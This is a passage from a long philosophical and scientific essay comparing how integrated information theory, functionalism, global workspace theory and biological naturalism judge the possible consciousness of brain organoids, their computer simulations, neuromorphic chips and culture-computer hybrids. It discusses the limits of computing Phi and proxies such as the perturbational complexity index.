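A functionalist could instead keep IIT's formulas and change what they apply to. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a framework that allows this. It arranges theories of consciousness by the level of description that is critical in each: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. It treats all five as levels of functional description, including intrinsic causal structure, which is IIT's level, and handles claims about special materials separately.

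On a functionalist version of IIT, the units would be the virtual machine's simulated neurons, which exist while the program runs. Their transition probabilities would go into the usual formulas. A perfect simulation of an organoid would then have the same Φ and cause–effect structure as the organoid. Loading a different program would change this structure, so the double dissociation that Findlay and colleagues found between function and causal structure would no longer apply.

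This version would give up the claim that consciousness requires physical parts that hold together by themselves, but it would still differ from ordinary computational functionalism. A simulated feed-forward network would have a φs of zero however well it performed, and two programs with the same outputs could differ in experience.

The main difficulty is deciding which virtual machine counts. A program might simulate the molecules in an organoid's neurons while running in an operating system that runs on a virtual machine. Choosing the level with the highest φs would give a definite answer, but the problem of building something out of nothing would return unless another rule limited the boxes. A functionalist could allow only the variables that the program updates. IIT's proponents would then ask why the way a programmer divides up the task should affect what the machine experiences.

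Chandaria and colleagues show how much such choices can matter. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on both how they read the evidence and how much weight they gave each level. They warn that these figures illustrate sensitivity to assumptions and do not estimate the true probability.

### Does the requirement follow from the axioms?

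Because the requirement for integrated units rules out the simulated neurons, a critic may suspect that IIT's proponents added it for that purpose. The timing gives this suspicion some support, since Tononi and Koch had already reached their verdict on simulated brains by 2014, when the theory had no such requirement.

The 2018 rules for closed boxes were looser than the present ones because a box did not need a positive φs of its own. The parts of a box had to contribute to its output, and boxes could not overlap. The box containing register A′ and buffer a meets both conditions, since buffer a contributes to A′ and the other box contains neither.

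Other dates count against the suspicion. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* included the requirement in December 2022, two years before Findlay and colleagues released their analysis of the 117-unit computer, so it was not a repair made after that computer produced an awkward result. It is unclear from the dates whether the requirement's designers had the older verdict in mind.

*Intrinsic units* also gives a reason for the change that is unrelated to computers. Under the earlier method, an investigator tested a system of larger units by cutting between their small parts, often through the units. This contradicted the idea that units have no internal structure from the system's own perspective. Cutting only between units removes the contradiction, but it also removes a safeguard against arbitrary boxes, so IIT needs another rule to exclude them. The example of the two people's brains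 shows that IIT would need such a rule even if computers did not exist.

The rule may not follow from the axioms, which describe a whole experience. Someone can notice that their experience is unified without learning whether each unit underlying it is unified too. IIT's proponents arrive at the rule by applying the postulates a second time, to the parts of the system, because they hold that something that exists as one cannot be built from units that don't exist as one.

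The proponents also apply the requirement selectively. They exempt the smallest units, which is why A and B can be the units of the loop although each has a φs of zero alone. They argue that the smallest units have no parts to be divided into. This is reasonable, but it is an argument about how physical things are built, and someone could accept every axiom and still reject it. The requirement is best seen as a well-motivated addition to the theory, and the conclusion about simulated neurons is no more secure than that addition.

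The rule also applies to living neurons. In the simplified neuron from 2018, influence runs only one way, from the synapses to the cell body to the place where spikes start. Such a neuron would have a φs of zero and could not be a unit under the current rule. Real neurons are more promising because a spike also travels back into the branches that receive signals. However, no one has shown that a living neuron has a higher φs than any system built from its parts.

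The eight-unit example in *Intrinsic units* shows how little a closed box can need to qualify as a unit. In each box, three of the four parts do nearly all the copying of the other box. The fourth part only weakly influences two of the others, but it provides the only path for influence to return from the output part to the rest of the box. Without it, the box would have a φs of zero and would not qualify.

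If neurons failed the test, the true units of an organoid might be synapses or whole groups of neurons. A rule designed merely to favour living tissue would probably not leave open whether neurons pass. But IIT's proponents have used the test to reject a computer's registers as units without yet showing that neurons pass it.

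## Can integrated information be worked out for a real culture or a real computer?

Nobody can currently calculate Φ for an organoid or for the processor that would simulate it, because both have too many parts. However, it is easier to check that a chip has little integrated information than that an organoid has a lot. A chip's circuit diagram already contains much of the information the calculation needs, and one well-chosen cut can show that a large part of the chip has little integrated information. In a living culture, an experimenter would have to get the same kind of information by intervening on the cells, and no single cut could show that the tissue is highly integrated.

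### States, sets and cuts

IIT's calculation requires knowing, for every state of the system, how likely each possible next state is. It then compares every set of units and tries every way of cutting each set. For neurons that are either on or off, the numbers grow as follows.

| Neurons | States | Sets that could be a complex | Ways to divide all the neurons into two or more parts |
|---|---|---|---|
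| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 115,974 |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵ |
| 1 million | A number with 301,030 digits | A number with 301,030 digits | A number with over 4 million digits |

The last column understates the work, because for each division IIT 4.0 also considers whether to sever each part's inputs, its outputs or both.

Suppose an experimenter could set every neuron and each trial took one second. Testing every state of ten neurons 100 times would take about 28 hours. Testing every state of 100 neurons just once would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. The tissue might also change during the experiment. In work by Nadimi and colleagues, organoids that had been repeatedly stimulated responded differently from the one that had not.

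Albantakis, who works on IIT in Tononi's department, cites this growth as one reason the theory's researchers rely on toy models, typically of three to six on–off units. She argues that findings about small modular, grid-like or random networks also apply to larger ones. Extending conclusions about the 117-gate computer to a commercial processor relies on the same kind of generalization.

### What a circuit diagram provides

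A logic gate with two inputs can receive four combinations of signals, and its designer has already specified its output for each. The rules for 117 such gates would fill 468 lines, although the machine would have more than 10³⁵ states. Because IIT assumes that units respond independently of one another given the present state, those lines determine the entire transition probability matrix without anyone having to write it out.

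In principle, the same shortcut works for neurons. But a complete table for one neuron with 1,000 inputs would have about 10³⁰¹ lines, and no diagram shows how the cells in a given organoid are connected. A researcher could assume a simple rule, such as adding up the inputs, and fit it to a manageable number of experiments. The result would be the fitted model's Φ, and it would apply to the organoid only if the model were accurate.

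The weakest cut is also easier to search for in the chip. Any single cut sets an upper limit on φs, as the cut through the narrow connection between two 50-unit blocks did in the earlier example. An engineer who finds such a bottleneck in the diagram can put an upper limit on the φs of every system that spans it without trying the other cuts. Proving that φs is high generally requires showing that no cut gives a low value.

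This advantage has limits. The argument doesn't apply to a set of gates that lies entirely on one side of a bottleneck, so showing that a chip contains no large complex means finding bottlenecks throughout it. The diagram also describes the chip only at the level of gates, whereas IIT requires a search over larger and smaller units. The most modest claim about an organoid is that it contains some complex, and this would require only one pair of neurons with a φs above zero.

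Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues (2019), in *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying*, look for a calculation that needs less computation. They start from the idea that the parts of a highly integrated system carry information about one another, so a short program should be able to reproduce the behaviour of the whole. They disturb the system, estimate how much the length of that program changes, and use the result to guide the search. They analyse systems in which the rules for every unit are already known. Those rules are known for a chip but not for a dish of neurons, so the method would leave the biologist's main problem unsolved.

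### Three model neurons

A study from March 2026, *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, applied the full calculation to something closer to nerve cells than logic gates are. Miłosz Danilczuk, Marek Pokropski and Piotr Suffczynski of the University of Warsaw used version 3.0 of the theory and only three neurons. An integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when it reaches a threshold. At each step, its voltage is

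V(t) = V(t − 1) + (Δt / τ) × [V(rest) − V(t − 1)] + (sum of the weights of the inputs that just fired)

A connection's weight is the number of millivolts that one spike adds to the receiving neuron's voltage. The time constant τ determines how slowly the effect of earlier inputs fades. If τ equals one time step, the effect disappears at once. After firing, the neuron returns to its resting voltage of 0 millivolts.

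Each neuron received input from the other two. The OR neuron fired at 50 millivolts or more, the AND neuron at 100 or more, and the XOR neuron at 50 or more but below 100. With weights of 50 millivolts and a τ of one step, the neurons behaved exactly like the logic gates they are named after, and Φ matched the published values for those gates. It was 1.92 when only the OR neuron was firing and 0.67 when all three were silent.

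Danilczuk and colleagues then varied the weights from 0 to 100 millivolts and τ from one to eight steps. For each setting, they started the network from all eight firing patterns, recorded which pattern followed which, and calculated Φ with software from IIT's developers.

Φ was zero at weights of 25 millivolts or less, because the neurons barely affected one another. It was mostly above zero between 37.5 and 87.5 millivolts. It was zero again at 100 millivolts, where the XOR neuron either fired in step with the others or received too much input to fire, and removing it made no difference to the rest. This resembles the majority network described earlier, whose many connections were redundant, and is another reason not to treat strong coupling in a culture as evidence of a high Φ.

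Averaged over the network's states, Φ tended to rise with τ, most clearly above two steps and at weights of 62.5 to 87.5 millivolts, but in two of the eight states it was higher at the shortest τ than at some longer ones. The trend also comes from the settings where the method is least reliable. When τ is longer than one step, the matrix records a silent neuron as "off" whether it is far from its threshold or just below it, although these two conditions lead to different futures. The matrix therefore contained fractional probabilities even though the network was deterministic. Danilczuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may break the calculation's assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to the next one.

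They found no relation between how complex the network's activity looked and its Φ, apart from a rough one across the whole range of weights, which arose because activity at the extremes was trivial and Φ was zero or very low. Complicated firing patterns could have a low or high Φ, and a network that stayed silent could have a relatively high Φ. They conclude that no one can reliably estimate Φ from spontaneous brain activity. This fits the theory, in which Φ depends partly on what silent units could have done, but they reached the conclusion by inspecting plots of three neurons, without a statistical test. The result is a further reason for caution about inferring Φ from an organoid's firing data.

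Danilczuk and colleagues also sent random spikes to the OR neuron. When they treated the source of the spikes as part of that neuron, and the spikes came every three steps on average, Φ fell in many states and rose in others, once by 420%. Averaged over all settings and states, however, Φ hardly depended on how frequent the spikes were. When they treated the source as a fourth unit, Φ was always zero, because nothing acted on the source.

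The set of four, made up of the three neurons and the source, has zero integrated information, but IIT would also consider the three neurons with the source as background. Their suggestion that the theory leaves out the external input an awake brain receives therefore goes too far. Version 3.0 made it difficult to treat the source this way because it required the background to stay fixed, but version 4.0 allows the background to be random.

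As with the simulated culture discussed earlier, the study's Φ belongs to any physical network with those transition probabilities, not to the computer that ran the model. So Danilczuk and colleagues do not contradict IIT's position on simulations when they write that artificial neuronal networks can have a Φ above zero. They add, citing Tononi and Koch, that their result does not necessarily mean such networks are conscious.

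More realistic neurons would quickly make the calculation impractical. Danilczuk and colleagues estimate that three neurons with ion channels and synapses, roughly like those in the simulated culture described earlier, would need 15 variables. Even if each variable had only two values, the network would have 32,768 states and its matrix would have about a billion entries.

### Proxies for Φ

Researchers who want a number for living tissue have to measure something other than integrated information itself. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue that every measure of integrated information applied so far to brain recordings is a proxy rather than an approximation. One quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and we can say how far apart they might be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's in this sense when engineers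 calculate the path of a rocket. A country's economic output is only a proxy for its standard of living, because no formula connects the two.

In 27 experiments on flat cultures, Mayama and colleagues used a proxy for integrated information. They estimated how much information each pair of selected electrodes carried jointly, used these values as the link strengths in a network, and looked for the weakest cut through it. They based the estimates on responses to stimulation, which is closer to what IIT requires than spontaneous activity would be. But the network's links had no direction, so the method could not find the one-way cut that makes the φs of a feed-forward chain zero. The experiments also sampled only the states that the stimulation produced.

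Proxies for Φ can also conflict. Barrett and colleagues report that in tests on simple simulated systems, changing a parameter often raised some proxies and lowered others. A rising score in a culture is therefore weak evidence about Φ unless someone has shown that the two rise together in similar systems.

### The perturbational complexity index

The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), the test for unresponsive patients mentioned earlier. A magnetic pulse excites a patch of the person's cortex while electrodes on the scalp record the response. Researchers then build a grid with one row for each location and one column for each moment. They enter a 1 wherever activity differs significantly from its level before the pulse and a 0 elsewhere, and they run a compression algorithm on the grid:

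PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns the algorithm finds, and L is the number of cells in the grid. H corrects for the proportion p of cells that contain a 1, and equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A grid that is as hard to compress as a random one with the same proportion of 1s scores about 1, and a very repetitive grid scores close to 0.

*‘Consciousnessoids’* describes two ways the score can be low. The response may stay near the site of the pulse, which suggests a lack of integration, or it may spread widely but take the same simple form everywhere, which suggests a lack of differentiation. IIT's claim that consciousness needs both integration and differentiation inspired the index.

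In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017) adapted the index to slices of ferret brain 0.4 millimetres thick. They replaced the magnetic pulse with an electrical one, delivered it 15 times about ten seconds apart, and recorded the firing near 16 electrodes. Left alone, the slices produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. Some slices then received noradrenaline and carbachol, which imitate chemical signals that keep the brain awake. Others received kainate, which makes neurons more excitable.

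| Condition | Slices of visual cortex | Firing compared with the active phase of the slow waves | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 29 | 1 | 0.103 |
| Noradrenaline and carbachol | 14 | About 1.5 times | 0.184 |
| Kainate | 15 | About 2.6 times | 0.117 |

Kainate increased firing the most but did not raise the index significantly in these slices. In the slow-wave state, the neurons responded to a pulse and then fell silent. When they resumed firing, their activity no longer depended on the pulse. The drugs that produced waking-like activity prevented that break, and the effects of a pulse lasted up to two seconds. In slices from other parts of the cortex, kainate did raise the index, though less than the other drugs did, so excitability may still matter.

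PCI rose less in flat cultures than in brain slices, where it had increased by about 80%. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (Colombi, Nieus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on rat neurons, in which carbachol increased a measure of spontaneous complexity by about 130% but PCI by only 22%. Without one unusual experiment, the increase in PCI was 11% and not statistically significant. Colombi and colleagues suspect that the cultures lacked the right architecture, such as strong recurrent connections, but they also used fewer drugs than D'Andola and colleagues had used on slices.

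An organoid has more structure than a flat culture but lacks the mature layers of a brain slice, so its score is hard to predict. *‘Consciousnessoids’* recommended the index for organoids in 2021, and Colombi and colleagues named organoids as a promising next step. Published proposals are easier to find than results. A result would also be hard to interpret. Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing values from cultures or slices with values validated in people. A change within one organoid, for example after a drug, would be more informative than a single score.

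### The score of a simulation

Even a reliable organoid score could not distinguish the tissue from a faithful simulation, because the index depends only on how recorded activity responds to pulses. The simulation would respond to the same pulses in the same way.

Researchers have already come close to this result with an ordinary model. In *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021) compared ferret brain slices with a simulated network of 2,500 neurons. They placed 20 virtual electrodes in the model and analysed its activity in the same way as the recordings from the slices.

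| Activity | Ferret slices | Simulated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Desynchronized, as in waking | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blocking one kind of inhibition lowered the index in the slices, and weakening the corresponding synapses in the model lowered it there too. The pulse entered the slices at one point but reached every neuron in the model, so the close agreement in the second row may be partly luck. Still, the result shows that a program on a conventional computer can score similarly to living cortex on this index.

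IIT's proponents would answer that these scores belong to the simulated neurons and that an investigator should test the hardware. The January 2026 paper *Beyond mimicry* proposes something similar, with one kind of perturbation test for digital systems, brain-like chips and organoids. In a digital system, the experimenter might flip bits in important registers and measure the complexity of what follows. But the score would depend on whether the experimenter recorded gates, memory cells or simulated neurons, and functionalists and IIT's proponents disagree about which of these are the real units.

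PCI can also be high when φs is zero. In a feed-forward circuit with many layers, each of which scrambles the output of the one before, flipping a single input could cause an irregular pattern of changes through all the later layers that would compress poorly. The circuit's φs would be zero because later layers never affect earlier ones. PCI may work well in human brains because they are full of loops, so a complex response usually does come from an integrated network. That reasoning does not extend to a computer, and it is uncertain whether it applies to an organoid.

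### Is Φ well defined?

More fundamentally, most real systems may have no correct value to calculate. Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano raised this objection in 2019, and Barrett and colleagues maintain that it still applies to IIT 4.0. The formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present state, but in many descriptions of a real system, the next state also depends on earlier states.

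A neuron that fires only if it receives pulses in two successive steps can be described simply as firing or silent, but this description doesn't record whether a pulse arrived one step earlier. When a pulse reaches the silent neuron, its probability of firing could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how often each history occurs. A description with a second variable for the earlier pulse would avoid this problem, but IIT has to compare all grains, including the simpler one. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a single grain with this kind of memory leaves the whole calculation undefined, and that IIT in its current form gives no output for brains.

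One possible repair is to treat all past histories as equally likely, but Barrett and Mediano found that the answer does not always converge as the histories get longer. Proponents of IIT could reply that the theory derives larger units from the smallest ones and has rules for the parts it leaves out. In the seven-unit machine, those rules gave the two registers a definite φs even though hidden buffers carried their signals. This reply works only if the smallest units have a complete description without memory. The machine's design specifies such a description, but nobody has one for a neuron, which is made of molecules and smaller particles.

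Barrett and colleagues add that IIT's method of treating all states as equally likely does not work for a continuous quantity without strict limits, such as a membrane voltage. They also point out that the most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields. Transistor voltages are continuous too, but engineers design chips so that, between clock ticks, the gates behave almost exactly like on–off units, with all the memory in the registers. The objection therefore weakens the verdict on the computer, at least when it is analysed at the level of gates, less than it weakens any value calculated for an organoid.

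Jake Hanson and Sara Walker raised another problem, that Φ may not be unique. The calculation repeatedly selects a maximum or a minimum, and when several candidates tie, the choice among them can change the value of Φ. Version 4.0 settles ties by explicit rules, as in the two-unit loop. Such rules can make the value definite without showing that the postulates require it. Barrett and colleagues think defenders of any repaired version would have to prove that no other algorithm fits the axioms.

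Exact ties should be common in computers, which contain many identical and very reliable parts. But if some cut leaves a set of gates unchanged, the set's φs is zero under any rule for handling ties. In a noisy culture, exact ties should be rare and near ties more of a concern. A small error in measuring the cells could change which cut appears weakest, and therefore the value of φs, as a rare copying mistake did in the two-unit loop.

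## Does the verdict depend on living tissue or on wiring?

Under IIT, any advantage that an organoid has over a computer comes from how its parts affect one another, not from being alive as such. Marshall and colleagues call the theory substrate-agnostic, meaning that the same formulas apply to any material. The theory's proponents already have a nonliving example with a high Φ in PQRS, the four-gate system that the 117-unit computer simulated. Chandaria and colleagues give its Φ as 391.25 ibits.

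Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved a much more general result. Take a ring of N on–off units in which each unit turns on if an odd number of three units were on: itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. If N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3, the ring has a higher φs than any smaller set of its own units, whatever state it is in. When all the units are on,

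Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where ⌊N²/8⌋ is N²/8 rounded down. The formula gives a minimum of about 36 ibits for 14 units and about 27 million for 20. For 100 units the minimum is above 10³⁴³. Three is an odd number, so a ring that starts with every unit on stays that way forever, and an observer would see 100 gates doing nothing. Barrett and colleagues think that someone can accept IIT without treating a high Φ as simply more consciousness, and they propose replacing it with several separate quantities. Even on their reading, the ring would count as a subject if no larger system containing it had a higher φs.

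Conversely, 117 living neurons arranged to follow the same rules as the gates of the small computer would, as a whole, have a φs of zero. Montoya and Montoya describe the culture that played Pong as the first Turing machine in a biological system. The experiment did not require the neurons to be arranged like a conventional Turing machine, but such a machine made of neurons would score no higher under IIT than one made of silicon.

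The verdicts on the tissue and on the program therefore do not cover cases that separate living tissue from wiring. One such case is a chip with a physical element for every neuron and matching connections between them. Another is a living culture that exchanges signals with a computer.

### A chip with one element per neuron

IIT's proponents accept that such a chip could be conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, an artificial brain of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met all the postulates and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. An exact causal copy of an organoid would therefore have the organoid's experience, if the organoid has any.

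The copy would have the same kind of experience as well as the same amount. Barrett and colleagues describe how IIT links a grid of connected units to the experience of space, and a one-way chain to the feeling that time flows. IIT attributes both to the pattern of connections, so a grid of transistors would support the experience of space as well as a grid of neurons would.

What remains conjecture is whether any chip that engineers could build would be a close enough copy. One element per neuron is not sufficient, for several reasons:

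- Each element must respond to its inputs with the same probabilities as the neuron it replaces, noise included.
- The connections must include every way in which the cells affect one another. A map of synapses would miss chemicals that spread through the tissue.
- Each element must qualify as a unit. An artificial neuron contains many smaller components, and φs might be highest among those, or among groups of artificial neurons.
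- The organoid's own units must be its neurons, and not its synapses or groups of neurons.

Chandaria and colleagues think neuromorphic chips, which physically imitate networks of neurons, are more likely than ordinary processors to be integrated. In the designs they describe, no central clock drives the chip. Each artificial neuron sends out a pulse only when it has received enough voltage from its neighbours. Some designs use memristors, which store a value and process signals in the same place, so the chip does not have to fetch data from a separate memory.

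These features remove some of the obstacles that kept the 117-unit computer from forming a large complex, but neuromorphic hardware would not necessarily form one. If a single circuit updated many artificial neurons in turn, those neurons would not count as units, for the same reason that simulated neurons do not. If all the pulses travelled over one shared line, that line could be a bottleneck.

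### The plan to analyse neuromorphic hardware

Marshall and colleagues proposed in 2025 to answer this by calculation. They would model a neuromorphic computer mathematically and program the model to reproduce the behaviour of a small target system, as they had done with the conventional computer. They would then search for complexes, work out the cause–effect structure of each, and compare the results with the target's. They name BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic platform available through the European research infrastructure EBRAINS, as a practical place to run such simulations.

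They list three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What it would mean for a neuromorphic simulation of an organoid |
|---|---|
| No meaningful cause–effect structure | The chip would be little better than a conventional computer |
| A rich structure unrelated to what the chip is simulating | The chip would have an experience of its own, which need not resemble the organoid's |
| A rich structure that matches the target's | The chip could share the organoid's experience |

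The middle outcome could arise in a programmable chip, which has a fixed physical layout and connections whose strength its builders adjust for each task. If most of the chip's causal structure came from the layout, it might be a subject whose experience stayed much the same whether it was simulating an organoid or doing something else. In that case, it would be wrong to assume either that a simulated seizure felt to the chip like a seizure or that the chip felt nothing.

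The calculation is harder for a neuromorphic network than for the conventional machine, because the network has parallel connections throughout, which leaves few shortcuts for finding the weakest cut. Marshall and colleagues plan to sample states and cuts at random and report φs with a margin of error, after checking the method on networks small enough to calculate exactly. They also need a way to compare two structures that does not depend on how their units are labeled.

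No results from this plan appear to have been published yet, so the claim that neuromorphic hardware could be conscious under IIT still rests on the hardware's general resemblance to networks that score well.

### A culture linked to a computer

In the Pong experiment, the culture and the computer each affected the other, so together they might form a system that is integrated to some degree. They would be a single subject only if the combined system had a higher φs than the culture alone or any other set of units that overlaps it.

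Tononi and Koch discuss a similar arrangement in the brain, where some circuits leave the cortex, pass through deeper structures and return. These circuits affect what a person experiences but do not seem to contribute to consciousness directly. Simulations by IIT's proponents show that such loops can remain outside the main complex even though the loops and the complex affect each other. By analogy, the computer could influence what a culture experiences without being part of the subject.

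A three-unit example shows what the verdict depends on. A and B are neurons, and C is a unit in the computer. B and C each copy A's last state. A sometimes copies C's last state and otherwise copies B's. All three are on.

| How often A follows the computer | φs of the two neurons, A and B | φs of one neuron and the computer, A and C | φs of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
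| 90% | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

If neuron A usually follows the other neuron, the two neurons form the complex and the computer is background. All three together score low because replacing the computer's signal with noise would change A's next state only 5% of the time. If A usually follows the computer, the complex consists of A and one electronic component, and the other neuron is left out. Under IIT, a single subject could therefore be part living and part nonliving.

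A real computer is much less suited to forming a joint complex with a culture than C, which responds in a single step. The parts that handle the culture's signal would have to qualify as units at a time step that also suits neurons, which is far longer than a processor's clock cycle. A culture in a closed loop with a conventional computer therefore probably remains a separate candidate, with whatever φs it has by itself. This is an inference from the rules, since nobody seems to have calculated φs for a real hybrid. Wiring a culture densely to a neuromorphic chip would make a joint complex more plausible.

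### Functions and the global workspace

Computational functionalists would say that the organoid, the program and the chip are either all conscious or all unconscious, if the copies preserve the relevant computations. The closed loop is different because adding a computer can change the computations. A functionalist would have to consider what the culture and the computer do together, and might count them as one system even where IIT would not.

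Functionalism alone does not specify which computations matter for consciousness. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that much of the brain's computation, including complicated processing, happens without experience, and that the reason is unclear. A functionalist therefore needs a more specific theory to judge whether an organoid is conscious.

Global workspace theory is the best known of these. It holds that many specialized processes work unconsciously and in parallel, competing for access to a central hub. The hub broadcasts the winning content back to all of them, and this broadcast makes the content conscious. An organoid probably has nothing like this. Its bursts of activity spread through much of the tissue, but it has no known specialized processes with different contents to compete or to receive the broadcast. A global workspace theorist can therefore agree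 with IIT that the simulation has no experience, but for a reason that applies equally to the organoid.

Global workspace theory can also be read more physically. In the human brain, information enters the workspace when a large group of neurons suddenly locks into self-sustaining activity, which researchers call ignition. Chandaria and colleagues argue that if this physical event matters, rather than the abstract selection and broadcast it carries out, then a program that simulates ignition might lack consciousness for much the same reason that a simulated fire does not burn. On that reading, a physical copy of the workspace could be conscious even if a simulation of it was not. This brings the theory closer to IIT, though it still requires a workspace.

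One argument that functional organization matters more than tissue comes from evolution. *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, published in September 2026, notes that complex cognition has developed in mammals, birds and cephalopods, whose brains are built very differently. It also uses the thought experiment of replacing neurons one at a time with artificial parts. The evolutionary evidence suggests that no single brain plan is required. But all these animals are alive, and all their brains have dense recurrent connections, so the comparison doesn't favor functionalism over the view that life or causal structure is what matters.

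### The appeal to life

Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on being a living thing of the right kind. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for a connection between consciousness and life, and gives reasons to doubt that computation is enough. A forum post titled *Only what is alive can be conscious* quotes part of his argument. He says that emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive correspond to predictions the brain makes as it regulates the body, and that these predictions are deeply rooted in an organism's need to keep regenerating itself to avoid falling apart.

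This explanation gives no reason to think the simulated organoid is conscious. The program represents voltages as numbers, but nothing it computes keeps the computer in existence. For the same reason, the explanation counts against consciousness in the chip, even if the chip's wiring is perfect. Biological naturalism and IIT disagree most clearly about the chip.

Biological naturalism's implications for the organoid itself are less clear. The cells are alive and use energy to stay alive, but the tissue has no heart rate, breathing or blood sugar to regulate, so it lacks the bodily predictions central to Seth's account. Chandaria and colleagues cite a stronger view, on which every cell has a basic sentience of its own. That would include kidney organoids and bacteria too. Someone who links consciousness to life could therefore see a brain organoid as many tiny subjects, one subject or none.

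Critics can also ask which property of living things is supposed to matter. In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose conditions that a physical system must meet before life or consciousness is plausible, including a constant flow of energy and processes that maintain one another. They argue that a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing small solid grains, meets the conditions for minimal physical autonomy without being biological. The grains can form spiral structures that channel the surrounding flow, and the flow holds the structures together. The structures dissolve at once if the power goes off, whereas anyone can pause and resume a simulation of them. Hinrichs and colleagues do not claim that the plasma is alive or conscious.

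The pause they treat as decisive is a doubtful dividing line, because some living things can also stop and resume. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them. The better argument is that an organoid's cells maintain themselves while the system runs, whereas a computer's condition does not depend on whether its simulated cells are thriving or dying. Functionalists and IIT's proponents would dispute whether that difference has anything to do with experience.

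### The argument from chip verification

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, give a reason to doubt that computers can be conscious, and it depends neither on life nor on integrated information. They ask whether consciousness affects what a system does. They call consciousness "dynamically relevant" if a conscious system develops differently from what a theory without consciousness would predict. In a theory of how a car moves, for example, a heavy load in the boot is dynamically relevant because it changes the car's path, but the colour of the seats is not.

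Their argument runs as follows:

1. Before selling a processor, engineers check both the design and the finished product to make sure that it follows its computational specification. They exclude or suppress any effect that would make it deviate.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, some effect must make the system deviate from the specification.
3. AI systems run on these processors.
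4. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious.

The same would apply to a simulated organoid on an ordinary processor. The argument would also cover a neuromorphic chip if engineers verified it against an exact digital specification. It applies less strongly to an analogue chip whose circuits only roughly follow a design. It does not exclude the organoid, because nobody has built one to a specification.

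Kleiner and Ludwig assume that consciousness is dynamically relevant. They don't claim to have shown this, but they support it by pointing out that experiments rely on it. When a volunteer presses a button to report having seen something, the report is useful only if it depends on whether the person consciously saw it.

This is a good reason to think that consciousness affects behaviour, but Kleiner and Ludwig's definition requires more. If consciousness just is some physical process in the brain, it would affect the button press, but a complete physical theory would already predict the press correctly. Kleiner and Ludwig prove that if consciousness makes a difference relative to one theory, it also does so relative to every more detailed theory beneath it, down to one that they say can in practice be thought of as quantum theory. On their definitions, a conscious brain would have to depart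 from the predictions of quantum theory. Many scientists who think that consciousness affects behaviour would not accept that.

The assumption also conflicts with the idea of a perfect simulation. If consciousness made neurons depart from the physics in the code, a simulation of a conscious organoid would gradually stop matching the tissue. The two would then no longer be functionally equivalent, and the difference might be detectable in recordings.

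The theorem gives little support to IIT's verdict on the computer. Kleiner and Ludwig think that IIT's metaphysics implies dynamical relevance, because on IIT experience is what fundamentally exists. But IIT's formulas calculate the experience from a given physical description, and the calculated experience doesn't affect what the system does next. Kleiner and Ludwig regard this as a fault in the formulas. They also define the consciousness of an AI system by what happens at the computational level and above, whereas IIT's proponents look for it in the hardware.

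### The article by Seth, Block and Tononi

In October 2026, Seth, Block and Tononi published *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* in *Nature*. According to its summary, language models can mimic thought and feeling with great skill, but neuroscience gives reason to think intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. This view has many opponents. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100.

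In their separate work, Tononi's doubts came from his concern with causal structure and Seth's from his concern with life. According to *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine*, the philosopher Ned Block has suggested that even if consciousness is computational in some sense, it may need biological machinery below the level of computation, such as the electrochemical processes in neurons.

They agree about AI as it exists, and would probably agree about an organoid simulated on a conventional computer. They would be less likely to agree about the chip with one element per neuron. If electrochemical processes are necessary, the chip would not be conscious however well its connections match the organoid's, and on Seth's grounds it would not be conscious because it isn't alive. Under Tononi's theory, it could have whatever consciousness the organoid has. "Perhaps never" therefore depends on different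 things for each of them, and for Tononi it depends on what kind of hardware people build.

| Position | Organoid | Program on a conventional computer | Chip with one element per neuron | Culture in a closed loop with a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | Conscious if some of its units form a complex | Almost no experience, and none of the organoid's | Same as the organoid if the causal structures match | Probably just the culture's own experience, if any |
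| Computational functionalism | Conscious if it performs the right computations | Same as the organoid | Same as the organoid | Depends on what the two compute together |
| Global workspace theory | Probably not conscious, for lack of a workspace | Same as the organoid on the usual reading | Same as the organoid | Probably not conscious unless the link creates a workspace |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | Alive, but without a body to regulate | Very unlikely to be conscious | Very unlikely to be conscious | Much the same as the organoid |
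| Block's suggestion | Has the right kind of machinery, which may not be enough | Lacks that machinery | Lacks that machinery | Only the neurons have it |
| Kleiner and Ludwig, if consciousness is dynamically relevant | Not ruled out | Not conscious | Not conscious if engineers verified it as a digital processor | Neurons not ruled out |

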